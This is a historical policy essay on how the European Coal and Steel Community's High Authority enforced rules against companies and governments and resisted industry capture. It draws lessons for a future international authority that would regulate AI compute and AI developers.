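The High Authority used Article 59 at least once, when the common market opened in February 1953. Scrap iron, which steelmakers melt down, was short, and scrap from outside the Community cost much more than scrap from within it. From 9 February to 15 March, the High Authority allocated scrap under the treaty's transitional rules and the paragraph of Article 59 that let it divide supplies among the states. In principle each country kept its own scrap, but Germany could send 5,000 tons to Italy, and France could send Italy 20,000 tons. *Activities of the Community* reports that Italy had needed 637,000 tons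 of imports in 1952, about a third of it from other members. The 25,000 tons were slightly more than Italy usually bought from other members in five weeks. No government had to give up much, so the episode is weak evidence that the High Authority could have imposed a painful division.

With coal, the High Authority used Article 59 as a threat. Coking coal was still in heavy demand in early 1953. The High Authority agreed not to start allocating it as long as producers delivered the minimum tonnages they had declared and exports of coking coal and coke outside the Community did not rise above the previous quarter's level. Producers and governments had good reason to accept, because otherwise the High Authority would have divided the coal itself.

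### Prices, cartels and mergers

In normal times the High Authority mostly regulated how companies sold their products. Every company had to publish its prices and could not charge comparable buyers different amounts, especially because of their nationality. A company could go below its list prices to match a competitor's delivered price. Coal and iron ore producers had to print their price lists, send them to the High Authority five days before they took effect, and give a copy to anyone who asked. *Decision No 31-53* (1953) dealt with steel price lists, and *Decision No 30-53* (1953) barred companies from disguising a discount as extra time to pay.

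All six governments had controlled coal prices before the common market opened, and the High Authority took over that job. It set an average maximum price and an absolute maximum price for each category of coal in the most important coalfields, capped scrap prices and left iron ore prices free. It hoped to free coal prices later, when there was more competition. It could also temporarily stop the Community's companies from dealing with buyers who repeatedly broke the price rules. If a company undercut its rivals by paying abnormally low wages, the High Authority could recommend that it raise them and, if it refused, fine it up to twice what it had saved.

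Article 65 banned agreements to fix prices, share markets or restrict production, investment or technical development. Such agreements were void, so companies could not enforce them in court. The High Authority could permit companies to specialise or to buy and sell jointly if this substantially improved production or distribution and did not give them power over prices. No national authority could overrule it on these questions, although it had long disputes with companies over them. Under a similar article, AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow their research would be breaking the law, even if a compute authority could lawfully order them to do so.

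The High Authority's strongest powers were over mergers. If companies merged illegally, it could order them to separate and fine them daily until they did. If they still refused, it could suspend the voting and other rights attached to the assets, have a court appoint an administrator, or organise a forced sale. If a company had become dominant without a merger, the High Authority first had to send it a recommendation. If the company did not comply, the High Authority could, after consulting the government concerned, set the company's prices or tell it what to make and deliver, even when there was no crisis or shortage.

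### Collecting a fine

The High Authority used the member states' bailiffs because it had none of its own. Before doing so, it had to give the company a chance to reply to the accusation. In *Acciaierie Laminatoi Magliano Alpi v High Authority* (1957), which concerned a fine over the publication of price lists, the Court held that a registered letter was enough. The chance to reply began when the postman handed the letter to an employee at the company's registered office.

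If a company did not pay a fine imposed by the High Authority, a minister in its country certified the decision, and officials attached the country's usual writ of execution. The High Authority did not have to prove its case again in a national court. It could also withhold money it owed the company, up to the amount of the unpaid fine. Governments had to let the proceeds of fines cross their borders despite currency controls.

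The High Authority was in a much better position than the Ruhr Authority, which had to ask the occupying powers to carry out its decisions. But the High Authority still depended on ministers to certify fines against their own countries' companies, and on national officials to collect them.

### Appealing to the Court

A company had one month to challenge an order addressed to it, and could use the same grounds as a government. It could challenge a general rule, such as an industry-wide quota system, directly only by claiming that the High Authority had abused its powers in a way that affected the company. A riskier option was to break the rule, wait for a fine, and contest the rule's legality when appealing the fine.

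A company could also go to the Court if the High Authority failed to take a decision that the treaty required and still had not acted two months after the company pointed this out. A company that suffered direct and particular harm from an unlawful decision could get compensation if the Community was at fault.

A company that appealed normally still had to obey the order or pay the sum due while the case continued, unless the Court granted a suspension. The main exception was an order to break up a merger. An appeal suspended that order automatically, because a breakup would have been hard to reverse.

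The Court had the most freedom when it reviewed fines. In the *Magliano Alpi* case, it held that it could reduce an excessive fine even if the company had not asked for a reduction. It had much less freedom over economic policy, where it could reconsider the High Authority's conclusions only if a company alleged an abuse of power or a clear misreading of the law. A steelmaker could argue that its quota was discriminatory or that the High Authority had skipped a required consultation, but persuading the judges that there was no crisis would have been much harder.

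## Could it make governments obey?

The High Authority could fine a steelmaker without anyone's approval, but it could not fine a government. It needed votes in the Council, which was made up of the member governments, to punish a member state or impose production quotas on mines and steelworks. During the coal crisis of 1958–59, it asked the Council for quotas but did not get enough votes.

### How the six ministers voted

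Article 28 of the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* favoured states with at least 20 per cent of the Community's coal and steel output in Council votes. Only France and West Germany produced that much. A proposal with four of the six votes therefore needed the support of at least one of them, and a proposal with three votes needed the support of both.

| In favour | Against | Result |
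|---|---|---|
| France, Belgium, Netherlands, Luxembourg | West Germany, Italy | Passes, with four votes and one large producer |
| Italy, Belgium, Netherlands, Luxembourg | France, West Germany | Fails, because no large producer is in favour |
| France, West Germany, Italy | Belgium, Netherlands, Luxembourg | Passes after a second reading |
| France, Belgium, Netherlands | West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg | Fails, because only one large producer is in favour |

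France and West Germany could therefore block anything by voting together, and they needed only one ally to pass anything the High Authority proposed. Neither could block a proposal alone, since each needed the other or two of the smaller states. The four smaller states could stop the two large ones only if all four voted together.

### Sanctions against a government

Article 88 set out what the High Authority could do about a state that broke the treaty.

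1. It heard the government's side, then recorded the breach in a reasoned decision and set a deadline for correcting it.

2. The government had two months to appeal to the Court, which could re-examine the whole case.

3. If the government missed the deadline or lost its appeal, the High Authority could ask the Council to approve sanctions by a two-thirds majority, which meant four of the six ministers.

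4. With that approval, it could withhold money it owed the state. It could also take measures that the treaty normally prohibited, or let the other members take them. For example, they might put a tariff on the offender's steel.

5. The government could appeal to the Court again, this time against the sanctions. If the sanctions had no effect, the High Authority brought the matter back to the Council.

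The article provided for no further steps after that. It also let the accused government vote, so that government could block any sanction with the support of two others. Withholding money was probably a weak threat, because most of the High Authority's spending went to companies and workers rather than to national treasuries. Countermeasures could hurt more, but they suspended part of the common market, which the High Authority was supposed to protect.

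Bailiffs could enforce the Community's rules against companies, but the last step against a government that broke them was a discussion among governments.

Governments also kept most of their control over trade with the rest of the world. Article 73 left import and export licences to each state, and the High Authority could only supervise and make recommendations. If a surge in coal imports threatened the Community's mines, the High Authority needed the Council's consent to recommend limits, as it did to set production quotas. It therefore could not order Italy to stop buying American coal.

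### The coal glut

For most of the Community's early years coal was scarce, and the High Authority expected it to stay scarce. Shaev (2021), in *Coal and common market*, traces the later glut partly to the Suez crisis of 1956, which interrupted Europe's oil supply. With the High Authority's encouragement, member countries built up huge stocks of coal and signed long-term contracts for American coal while shipping was expensive. René Mayer, Monnet's successor as president of the High Authority, told a parliamentary committee that American coal would not be a major problem because freight rates would stay high, but the rates plunged once the crisis ended. The High Authority had also recommended opening new pits, especially in the Ruhr.

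Better forecasts were available. In the spring of 1957 Heinrich Deist, a German social democrat in the Assembly, predicted that freight rates would fall and that Ruhr coal would lose the Italian market to American coal. He expected coal's share of the Community's energy consumption to fall from 69 per cent in 1955 to 49 per cent over twenty years. Even he was far too optimistic, since the share had fallen to 36.3 per cent by 1965.

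Piero Malvestiti, who became the High Authority's president in September 1959, defended its record by telling the parliament that the High Authority had warned the coal industry about competition from other fuels as early as 1955. Shaev's evidence does not rule this out, because the High Authority could have foreseen that oil would gain ground in the long run and still have badly misjudged the next three years.

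In 1958 the Community's mines produced 246.4 million tons of coal, only 0.6 per cent less than in 1957. Sales fell much further. The European Community's *The Presidents Salute U.S. World Trade Fair* (1959), an issue of its American bulletin, puts the drop in apparent consumption at about 35 million tons. Customers burned only about 15 million tons less, and most of the remaining drop came from their using up stocks they had built up in 1957. The bulletin also cites slower economic growth, falling demand from railways and gasworks, and competition from oil and gas.

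Stocks of unsold coal at the mines rose from about 7 million tons in 1957 to 21.3 million at the end of August 1958. A year later they stood at 32.5 million tons, nearly seven weeks of production, according to *Commission Urges New Liberal Trade Moves* (1959), a later issue of the same bulletin.

West Germany and Belgium suffered most. TIME's *Western Europe Old Habits*, from the spring of 1959, reports more than 14 million tons of surplus coal in the Ruhr, where 20,000 miners had lost their jobs, and another 7 million tons in Belgium. The Ruhr mines were among the most competitive in Europe, but many Belgian ones had been too expensive even in good years. Belgian owners had received five years of protection and aid, partly at the expense of German and Dutch mines, and had not used the time to reorganise.

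### The vote of May 1959

In autumn 1958 the High Authority first encouraged governments to subsidise coal stocks, burn more Community coal and limit imports. By early 1959 this had failed. Gerard Nederhorst, a Dutch Labour member of the Assembly, complained that the High Authority had left the whole problem to governments. Its president, Paul Finet, conceded that the measures so far were insufficient and announced that he would propose declaring a manifest crisis.

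The High Authority sent its plan to the Council on 18 April. It wanted to freeze stocks, set production quotas, restrict imports and pay more to workers who lost wages. The ministers met on 4 May, when West Germany proposed a different plan that included special help for Belgium. The High Authority sent a revised version on 11 May, according to a chronology from CVCE. The Assembly supported intervention, after its members argued for weeks over whether to use the word "crisis", which had legal consequences under the treaty.

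The High Authority was in a poor position to insist because its members' six-year terms had run out in February and the governments had repeatedly put off choosing their successors. Enzo Giacchero, one of its nine members, later described it as a caretaker body with its hands tied behind its back. The treaty forbade governments to give members instructions, but it let governments decide when to appoint them.

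When the ministers voted in Strasbourg on 14 May, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg supported the plan, while France, West Germany and Italy opposed it (Laybourn, 1959, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan*, *Le Monde*). Luxembourg's minister agreed only conditionally at first, and gave a firm answer after the French chairman, Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, pressed him several times. CVCE's *The ECSC in difficulties* reports that all six governments opposed the plan, but Laybourn was reporting from Strasbourg at the time and gives each country's vote.

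The plan would have passed if either France or West Germany had changed its vote, even with the other still opposed. Italy's support would not have been enough, because a fourth vote from a small producer would not have met the 20 per cent condition. A second reading would not have helped either, because both large producers were against the plan.

Each government had its own reasons. Jeanneney told reporters that most ministers did not think the crisis was widespread and expected the market to improve soon. They also thought that quotas would hold companies back and that a supranational authority should not restrict what individual companies produced. France was in a different phase of the economic cycle from its partners and did not want the same measures for every country. TIME reports that the French had hinted they might disobey an order to cut production, because it would help the Belgians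 by "exporting unemployment into France".

Ludwig Erhard, the German economics minister, opposed quotas and preferred to tax competing fuels. His government had already put a duty of $4.76 a ton on American coal. West Germany also said it feared a drift towards central planning. That objection is a little hard to believe, because Shaev lists production quotas among the measures in Germany's own 1958 national programme. The government seems to have objected less to quotas than to the High Authority setting them.

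Italy mined little coal and wanted to keep buying cheap American coal. The Dutch had also resisted import limits but eventually voted for the plan. Dirk Spierenburg, a member of the High Authority, said afterwards that governments feared that if they accepted Community quotas for coal, they might have to accept them in a steel crisis too, as they did in 1980.

### What governments did instead

Belgium had warned that it would separate its coal market from the rest of the Community if the Council found no solution. The ministers spent the evening of the vote putting together a rescue. They backed raising aid for Belgian miners on short time from $2 million to $5 million, enough to pay them an extra 20 per cent of their former wages until September. They also agreed in principle that Belgium could subsidise its coal sales. The High Authority would supervise the prices and pay part of the labour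 costs of closing pits.

A full programme was ready by the end of July. Belgium would cut its capacity by 5.5 million tons, to 23.4 million, by 1962. In the Borinage, the worst-hit coalfield, nine of the fourteen pits would close. The closures would put 27,000 miners out of work, and 17,500 of them would need help to find other jobs. The High Authority set aside $11.5 million for this. It also authorised Belgium to spend up to $18.5 million of its own money in 1959 subsidising the sale of 8 million tons of coal. Pits that could already compete would get none of the subsidy.

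Belgium had ignored years of appeals to modernise, but it accepted a timetable for closing the pits when it needed help. The Council made the High Authority's aid to the miners conditional on Belgium closing the pits on time, and the Belgian government had to advance the money itself until it did.

The Belgian government still acted alone when that suited it. On 7 September 1959 it published two decrees. The first required importers of Dutch coal to submit their plans so that the government could issue licences, and the second banned exports of Belgian coal to Germany. Both seemed to break the treaty's most basic rule, that coal should move freely among the six member states. Producers and dealers had already complained that Belgian officials were delaying import licences for Community coal.

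The High Authority demanded an explanation. At a meeting on 29 September, the Belgians replied that the first decree was only a statistical check and that they had not enforced the second. The High Authority accepted this, along with a promise of advance notice in future. That may have been the right decision, but going further under Article 88 would have required four votes in the Council, and three governments had defeated the High Authority's main plan only four months earlier.

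Other governments also relied on their own measures, cancelling import contracts, shortening working hours and cutting production. From January to August 1959 the Community's mines lost 9.7 million tons of output to part-time working, and production over the first nine months was 6 per cent lower than a year earlier. Output fell without Community quotas, but each country decided for itself who would bear the loss.

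Meanwhile the French government wanted to revise the treaty to curb the High Authority's supranational powers, but an amendment needed the agreement of all six governments. The Benelux countries and Italy were expected to object, and Bonn's first reactions were very reserved. The rules that made it hard for the High Authority to use its powers against governments also made it hard for one government to remove those powers.

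### The ban on subsidies

The ban on subsidies is a better test of whether governments obeyed the treaty than production quotas are, because the ban did not need the Council's consent and quotas did. Article 4 prohibited state aid to coal and steel "in any form whatsoever". Article 67 allowed a narrow exception. If a government's policies raised its coal or steel companies' costs enough to distort competition seriously, the High Authority could let the government compensate them, on terms agreed in advance.

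The ban was already proving hard to enforce before the glut. In 1956 the German government awarded coal miners a bonus at public expense. Everyone on the Assembly's common market committee agreed that miners should be the best-paid industrial workers, but wages made up 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of coal, and the Community also wanted coal to be cheap. The state bonus raised miners' pay without raising the mines' costs, but it also gave German mines an advantage over their competitors. Members of the High Authority objected to state financing, but one German socialist who had opposed the bonus admitted that nobody could take it away once miners had it.

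The Dutch coal mines of Limburg, which competed with the German ones, took the High Authority to court for tolerating the bonus. In 1961 the Court ruled in their favour in case 30/59, holding that the bonus was an illegal subsidy. The treaty therefore gave companies a way to challenge another country's subsidies, even when the High Authority would rather have avoided a dispute. But the judgment came five years after the bonus was awarded, and by then the coal shortage had become a glut.

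Demand for subsidies continued after the judgment. The High Authority and the European trade union federations revived the idea of a Community-wide bonus, which would have removed the discrimination between German miners and the Community's other miners. A broader plan for a European Miners' Statute failed because of the same resistance to supranational power that had defeated the quotas. In the early 1960s Belgium and France introduced national subsidies for their mines, and West Germany already had its own.

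In 1965 the High Authority approved the aid that governments had been paying for the previous seven years. Shaev calls this "a recognition of defeat". The High Authority used Article 95, which permitted measures the treaty had not foreseen if every minister agreed. Each government consented to the others' subsidies in return for keeping its own. The High Authority could now examine the aid and attach conditions to it, although the treaty had set out to abolish such aid.

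### Did the Community fail its first serious test?

One view is that supranational power collapsed as soon as it became inconvenient. The High Authority judged that there was a crisis that only Community measures would solve. The ministers overruled it, and governments protected their own miners. The Community's own bulletin admitted in the autumn of 1959 that one or more governments could undermine the whole structure by systematically defying the High Authority. It concluded that building Europe would depend on governments' good will for some time.

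The other view is that the treaty worked as intended. It required the Council's consent to quotas because quotas could close mines and put people out of work, and the ministers were accountable to voters for that. Jeanneney made this argument himself. He denied that the Council was trying to take away the High Authority's power to act in a manifest crisis, and said it had only refused to let the High Authority use that power for a plan that was too interventionist.

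The ministers also had some reason to doubt the High Authority's judgement. It had recommended new pits shortly before the glut, and it planned as if a permanent loss of customers were partly a temporary fall in demand. Its quotas would have spread the cuts across efficient and inefficient mines, when the Community needed to close the inefficient ones. Pithead stocks grew by only 42,000 tons in August 1959, compared with over a million in August 1958, so the ministers who expected some relief were right, but only in the short run. Coal kept losing customers to oil for years.

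The second view is convincing about the vote of May 1959. The founders had deliberately given governments a veto, so using it was not disobedience and hardly a failure of the Community. But this view does not explain the subsidies. Governments had promised not to pay them, the High Authority could object without anyone's consent, and the Court confirmed that the ban applied as written. The governments paid them anyway, and the Community changed its rules to allow them.

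The High Authority's power over companies gave it little power over governments when national jobs and energy supplies were at stake. It could fine a mine for selling coal at the wrong price, but when a finance ministry paid the mine's losses, the Authority had to act against a government that also had a vote on the sanctions. A compute authority would have the same difficulty if a member government subsidised a forbidden data centre or ran one itself. The difficulty would be greater if the voting rule gave extra weight to the countries with the most compute.

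The High Authority had its greatest success with the Belgian government, by offering it money with conditions attached. This worked because Belgium was small, had run out of places to put its coal and could not easily pay for the mine closures alone. The governments with the most AI compute are rich, and an international authority could offer them very little that they could not buy themselves.

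## Did the companies capture the authority?

Companies had no votes in the Council, but they had other ways to influence the High Authority. They had most of the information it needed to regulate them, and they ran its scrap-metal fund. The High Authority also let the Ruhr's coal mines sell their output jointly for years, although the treaty banned cartels.

A regulator that lets companies break a rule may be captured, or it may lack the staff and political support to stop them. Showing capture requires evidence that the industry both shaped a decision and gained from it. In several of the Community's best-known cases, there is evidence of only one of these.

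### The rules against industry influence

Article 9 of the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* forbade the High Authority's members to take instructions from companies or trade associations. It also banned them from holding coal or steel interests while in office and for three years afterwards. The Court could remove a member for serious misconduct.

Article 9 did not cover the staff. Tony Rollman, a senior steel official at the High Authority, had worked for the secretariat of the International Steel Cartel in 1935 and 1936. In 1950 he had proposed that governments, industry and labour run the sector together through a steel board. Max Kohnstamm, the High Authority's secretary, warned Monnet in August 1953 that Rollman did not believe a revolution in the European economy was possible. But the High Authority needed people who understood steel, and the steel industry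 was the obvious place to find them.

The Council decided which producers' associations and unions got seats on the Consultative Committee. Each organisation nominated two people for every seat, and the Council chose between them. Members did not have to follow their organisation's instructions.

Producers had only a third of the Committee's seats. But miners and mine owners both wanted to keep their mines open, so on protection the industry could hope for the support of two-thirds of the members. The Committee also had limited influence. When Italy complained in 1954 that the High Authority had not consulted the Committee properly, the Court of Justice (1954) read the minutes and decided that "a collection of opinions" from the meeting was enough.

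Article 5 made the High Authority more dependent on companies. It required the Community's institutions to use as little administrative machinery as possible and to work closely with "the interested parties". The founders therefore planned for the High Authority to have a small staff and rely on industry.

### Price lists and the Monnet rebate

Steel companies had to publish their prices from May 1953, so that buyers could compare offers and the High Authority could spot discrimination. The system broke down within months. In *Opinion of Mr Lagrange* (1954), Maurice Lagrange, an advocate general (an officer of the Court who advises the judges on each case), thought it clear that companies in each country had agreed their list prices among themselves. This did not surprise him, because governments had long controlled steel prices with the industry's help. By his account, demand then weakened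 and companies sold steel well below their list prices without publishing new ones, probably because they feared that publishing lower prices would make prices fall faster.

The High Authority fined nobody for this and took no action against the price agreements. After eight months, it relaxed the rule. From January 1954, a company had to publish a new price list only if its average price over the previous 60 days differed from the old list by more than 2.5 per cent. This tolerance became known as the Monnet rebate or Monnet margin. Companies had to report their average, smallest and largest deviations to the High Authority twice a month.

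For example, a steelmaker with a list price of $100 a ton could sell a quarter of its steel at $90 and the rest at $100. Its average price would be $97.50, exactly 2.5 per cent below the list, so it would not have to publish anything. Charging comparable buyers different prices was still illegal, but a buyer who paid $100 could no longer learn from the list that another buyer had paid $90.

It looks like capture that the companies broke the price rules and the High Authority then made much of what they were doing legal. Alter and Steinberg (2007), in *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*, report that the High Authority admitted in 1954 that breaking the rules was more common than following them. They also describe two early scholars' views of the new rule. William Diebold thought it showed that the High Authority could not enforce the treaty, while Ernst Haas thought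 it showed flexibility.

But part of the steel industry opposed the rebate. Two Italian steel associations challenged it in court, along with the French and Italian governments. Strict price lists can help a cartel by letting its members check whether others are undercutting the agreed price. Secret discounts make undercutting harder to detect. The rebate may therefore have weakened the price agreements that the High Authority had failed to attack directly.

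In *France v ECSC High Authority*, decided on 21 December 1954, the Court annulled the rebate, although it accepted that the High Authority could consider low prices and the prevention of cartels when it wrote its publication rules. The Court held that companies had to make their exact prices available to anyone interested before they sold anything, and that reporting prices only to the High Authority was not enough. It let the twice-monthly reports continue.

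According to Alter and Steinberg, companies still sold at prices that differed from their lists. They conclude that "the only actor truly being held to ECSC rules" was the High Authority. This slightly overstates the case, since the High Authority did fine the Italian steelmaker Magliano Alpi over its price lists. Still, the Court could strike down a lax rule much more easily than it could make the High Authority enforce a strict one.

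The High Authority knew that steel companies were ignoring their price lists, and it probably knew why. Its main problem was that, in its first year, it was too reluctant to fight most of the industry.

### The scrap fund

The scrap fund is better evidence of capture, because the High Authority gave companies part of its job. Imported scrap cost more than scrap from within the Community. From April 1954, every company that bought scrap had to pay into a fund that subsidised buyers of imported scrap. Scrap from broken-up ships counted as imported.

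Two cooperative companies in Brussels, the Joint Bureau of Ferrous Scrap Consumers and the Imported Ferrous Scrap Equalization Fund, ran the system. They worked out how much each steelmaker owed, decided what evidence a subsidy claim needed and checked the documents. The steel industry therefore helped set its own levy and approve its own subsidies.

The Bureau's board also granted exemptions. Court of Justice records from a later dispute mention two, for the Dutch company Breedband and the Italian company Breda. Another company asked for the same treatment. In May 1958 the Bureau told it to pay, citing a December 1957 letter in which the High Authority refused to exempt scrap from within a company's own group.

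The subsidy also gave dealers a reason to pass off ordinary scrap as ship scrap. Mr Van der Grift, the head of the iron and steel department in the Dutch economics ministry, signed false certificates for about 22,000 tons. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of 14 December 1962* (1962) records that investigators later found other frauds and irregularities in several countries. By April 1961 they had identified 229,889 tons of wrongly subsidised scrap, or 1.8 per cent of the roughly 13 million tons that were imported or counted as imported. The High Authority thought there was probably more.

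The losses were modest for such a large scheme, but the checks were poor. The High Authority's vice-president complained that the scheme's regional offices had kept files too long and that some had ignored instructions to inspect certificates. A French steelmaker that sued for damages argued that someone should have noticed when a small Dutch company supplied more than 22,000 tons of ship scrap in one year.

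A Mr Worms reported on the frauds in November 1957. The Fund ordered an inquiry the following March, and the High Authority took over its supervision only in September. Worms later sued the High Authority in the Court of Justice, alleging that the Bureau and Dutch scrap dealers had boycotted him.

In 1965 seven Italian steel companies claimed that the High Authority had made a secret compromise with the Council in 1954, under which it would supervise general supply policy and leave the Brussels bodies to manage themselves. Gand (1965), in *Opinion of Mr Advocate-General Gand*, wrote that no such compromise could have released the High Authority from its duties. He found that the Brussels bodies had worked badly and that the High Authority was at fault for failing to supervise them. But he advised the Court to dismiss the claims for damages as premature, because the High Authority was still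 trying to recover the money.

The most important legal challenge to the fund began before the frauds became public. Two medium-sized Italian steel companies, both called Meroni, refused to pay their contributions, and the High Authority ordered them to pay. They complained that nobody had explained how it calculated the sums. Patrin (2021) uses the Court's files in *Meroni Behind the Scenes* to show that the two companies also accused large Italian steelmakers of dominating the Brussels bodies and said that the contributions hurt small companies most.

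The High Authority replied that it had adopted the Brussels figures and could not explain them without interfering in another body's work. This was a bad argument, because it left a company unable to challenge either the Brussels bodies, which were private, or the High Authority, which disclaimed responsibility. The High Authority later said instead that the bodies had only applied criteria it had already set, but the judges concentrated on its original defence.

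On 13 June 1958 the Court annulled both demands for payment. It ruled that the High Authority could not give an outside body wider powers than it had itself, so the Brussels bodies also had to give reasons and could be challenged in court. The High Authority could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers" that a court could check against objective criteria. In the passages that Patrin reproduces, the judges distinguished such powers from wide discretion, which could let the delegate carry out its own economic policy.

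For example, the High Authority could have let a private body add up each company's scrap purchases and multiply them by a rate the Authority had fixed, but it could not let that body use its own judgement to set the rate.

The *Meroni* ruling is still important in EU law. Britain relied on it to challenge the power of the EU's securities regulator to restrict short selling (betting that a share price will fall). In 2014 the Court applied the *Meroni* rule and decided that the regulator's powers were limited enough to comply. *Meroni* had much less effect on the scrap scheme. The High Authority took back the decisions on 1 August 1958, and the scheme closed at the end of November, so officials made them for only the last four of its 56 months.

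The fund is an example of some companies capturing a public task at the expense of others, not of a united industry exploiting its regulator. Every subsidy paid on false papers raised the contributions of honest steelmakers, and Meroni thought its larger competitors benefited.

### Selling the Ruhr's coal

The Ruhr's mines had sold their coal through a single organisation, which the occupying powers required them to replace. The new organisation, known as GEORG, adopted its trading rules on 5 February 1953, five days before the common market in coal opened.

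GEORG's rules raised the amount of coal a wholesaler had to sell each year to buy directly from the mines, from 6,000 tons to 48,000. Friedrich Stork, a Westphalian dealer that could not reach the new minimum, sued GEORG in a German court in April 1953. Only the High Authority could decide whether a cartel was legal under the treaty, so the case depended on its answer, which it gave in November 1957.

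Lagrange (1958), in *Opinion of Mr advocate-general Lagrange*, explained how GEORG stayed legal in the meantime. A High Authority rule of July 1953 let existing cartels continue until the High Authority refused them permission, as long as they applied by the end of August. The High Authority counted any cartel formed before the common market opened as existing, even if it was formed after the treaty. Lagrange found this reading "far from convincing", although the Court had accepted it in an earlier case. GEORG therefore gained from every month the High Authority took to decide. When the High Authority finally replied to the German court, it said the cartel ban had not applied to GEORG's rules at the time.

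A lack of information does not explain the delay. The High Authority sent questionnaires to sixteen organisations in July 1953 and had all the replies by early October. Monnet and the head of its cartel office suspected that some of the organisations were breaking the treaty.

In February 1956 the High Authority replaced GEORG with three sales agencies, Geitling, Präsident and Mausegatt, and a joint office. One of its members said in a speech, published by CVCE, that the mines' application essentially followed the High Authority's own guidelines. The mines may have given in, or the two sides may have settled on terms both could accept. The mines formally had to compete a little more, but they still sold jointly and had a common office. The new rules, which CVCE also reproduces, kept a minimum sales requirement for wholesalers. The Court later held that the agencies could not justify shutting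 out dealers just because fewer were easier to deal with.

The High Authority was much firmer in 1960. On 20 May, 38 mining companies asked for permission to sell through one agency again, and the High Authority refused on 22 June. Roemer (1962), in *Opinion of Mr Roemer*, summarised the reasons. The agency would have controlled the sale and price of a substantial part of the Community's coal. The mines argued that oil and imported coal now left them little power over prices, but the High Authority found that Ruhr prices had not closely followed the price of either. West Germany also taxed fuel oil and put a duty on imported coal, which protected the mines from this competition.

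The state of North Rhine-Westphalia supported the mines in court. Meanwhile, the High Authority and the Council proposed amending the treaty to allow agreements covering a whole coalfield, but the Court of Justice rejected the amendment as too vague. In its *Judgment of 18.5.1962* (1962), the Court also upheld the refusal to allow the single agency. According to a summary of *Geitling Ruhrkohlen-Verkaufsgesellschaft and Others v ECSC High Authority*, the Court defined the power to determine prices as the ability to keep them appreciably different from the level competition alone would produce.

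The Economic History Society's *The Ruhr's mining industry and its power struggle with the High Authority* uses this dispute to argue that historians have underestimated the High Authority. The High Authority broke up the Ruhr's old sales structure even though the mines, backed by the German government, fought hard to keep it. This is the best evidence in the coal record against capture. But the proposed amendment, which the Court blocked, shows that the High Authority was willing to loosen the law for the mines.

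The Ruhr eventually got a dominant coal seller in a different way. In November 1969 the European Commission, the High Authority's successor, let the mining companies transfer their pits to a new company, Ruhrkohle AG. Because of its strong market position, Ruhrkohle had to get the Commission's approval before changing its terms of business. By then coal had lost so many customers to oil that a coal monopoly was much less dangerous than it would have been in 1953.

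### Steel cartels and mergers

Steelmakers also cooperated on exports. In 1953 companies in Belgium, France, Luxembourg and West Germany agreed in Brussels on minimum prices for steel sold outside the Community. The High Authority did not act against the agreement because the treaty's cartel ban protected competition only within the common market. Foreign buyers had no seats on the Consultative Committee and no minister in the Council, so nobody in the Community's institutions had much reason to take their side.

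The Ruhr's steel companies regrouped through mergers. According to Alter and Steinberg, the effort to keep German heavy industry broken up had weakened by 1952 and had ended by 1958. In 1963 the High Authority approved the merger of August Thyssen-Hütte and Phoenix-Rheinrohr, both of which came from the same pre-war combine.

German steelmakers gained from this, but it is hard to say they captured the High Authority. The treaty allowed mergers that did not give a company power over prices or let it escape competition, and larger plants could be more efficient. The French government was arranging mergers among its own steelmakers for the same reason. The fear behind the break-up had also faded. Alter and Steinberg find that German industry was in no position to dominate the European market.

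The Commission was still enforcing the cartel rules four decades later. In February 1994 it fined fourteen producers of steel beams a total of about 104 million ecus, the euro's predecessor, for fixing prices, sharing markets and exchanging confidential information. The companies replied that Commission officials had known about their cooperation and encouraged it. This defence was awkward for the Commission, which had spent much of the 1980s managing steel output with Eurofer, the producers' association. The Court of First Instance later reduced many of the fines but upheld most of the findings.

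The Commission was less successful against producers of reinforcing bars for concrete. The Court of First Instance annulled their fines because the Commission had relied only on the coal and steel treaty, which had expired (European Court of Justice notice, 2007). The Commission had to start again under other powers.

### How independent was the High Authority?

Alter and Steinberg describe the Community as mainly "a paper tiger". They quote the historian John Gillingham, who concluded in 1991 that it had neither reformed business practices nor changed the relationship between public authority and private power. Gillingham thought the Schuman Plan had a great political effect because it ended the contest to dominate Europe's heavy industry, but he did not think the High Authority's regulation had much to do with it.

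Dirk Spierenburg and the historian Raymond Poidevin are more sympathetic to the High Authority in *The History of the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community* (1994). They present it as a real executive that lost influence mainly because governments stopped supporting it. Spierenburg was a member for ten years, so he was partly judging his own work, but he also knew which decisions its members had fought over.

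These writers disagree most about how to measure independence. Gillingham looks for changes in how companies behaved and finds few. Spierenburg and Poidevin give more weight to what the High Authority tried to do and who obstructed it. Neither approach mainly blames industry. Alter and Steinberg also blame governments, which preferred separate national markets, though they add that companies were happy to avoid competition. When an industry and its government want the same thing, it can be impossible to tell which one the regulator gave in to.

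The number of lawsuits is some evidence against complete capture. The Court heard 226 coal and steel cases from 1953 to 1963, and companies would have had little reason to bring so many against a regulator that always did what they wanted. They also used the Court against each other's governments, as when German steelmakers spent five years fighting Italy's failure to publish its trucking rates. From 1964 to 1969, the Court heard an average of only 5.5 cases a year. Alter and Steinberg suggest that the High Authority was no longer making many decisions worth contesting.

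Companies therefore partly captured the High Authority in its handling of the scrap fund, and it was too patient with the Ruhr mines before 1956. But its refusal in 1960 is hard to explain if the coal industry controlled it.

### AI companies and their regulators

AI has far fewer companies than coal and steel did. Nvidia designs most of the chips sold for AI, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits on those chips. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the strongest public models. Google also designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so a regulator could depend on one company for facts about several stages of the industry.

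Having so few companies would make inspection easier. The High Authority's small staff had about a thousand companies to watch, while a compute authority of the same size could assign dozens of people to each large developer. But smaller companies and dealers, such as Meroni and Stork, did much to expose the High Authority's failures. Many small AI companies rent their computing power from the largest companies, and they might hesitate to sue a supplier they cannot replace.

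Regulators would still depend on these companies for facts, as they do now when developers report their own compute figures. Independent evaluators can help, but a company that admits them voluntarily can limit what they see and publish. If it withholds the most informative evidence, outsiders cannot properly check the evaluators' conclusions.

A compute authority should therefore have the High Authority's power to demand information and its duty to protect trade secrets. It should decide for itself what to redact, and let a court see the full evidence when someone challenges its decision. The full publication that the Court required for steel prices would be a mistake for research methods that rivals could copy.

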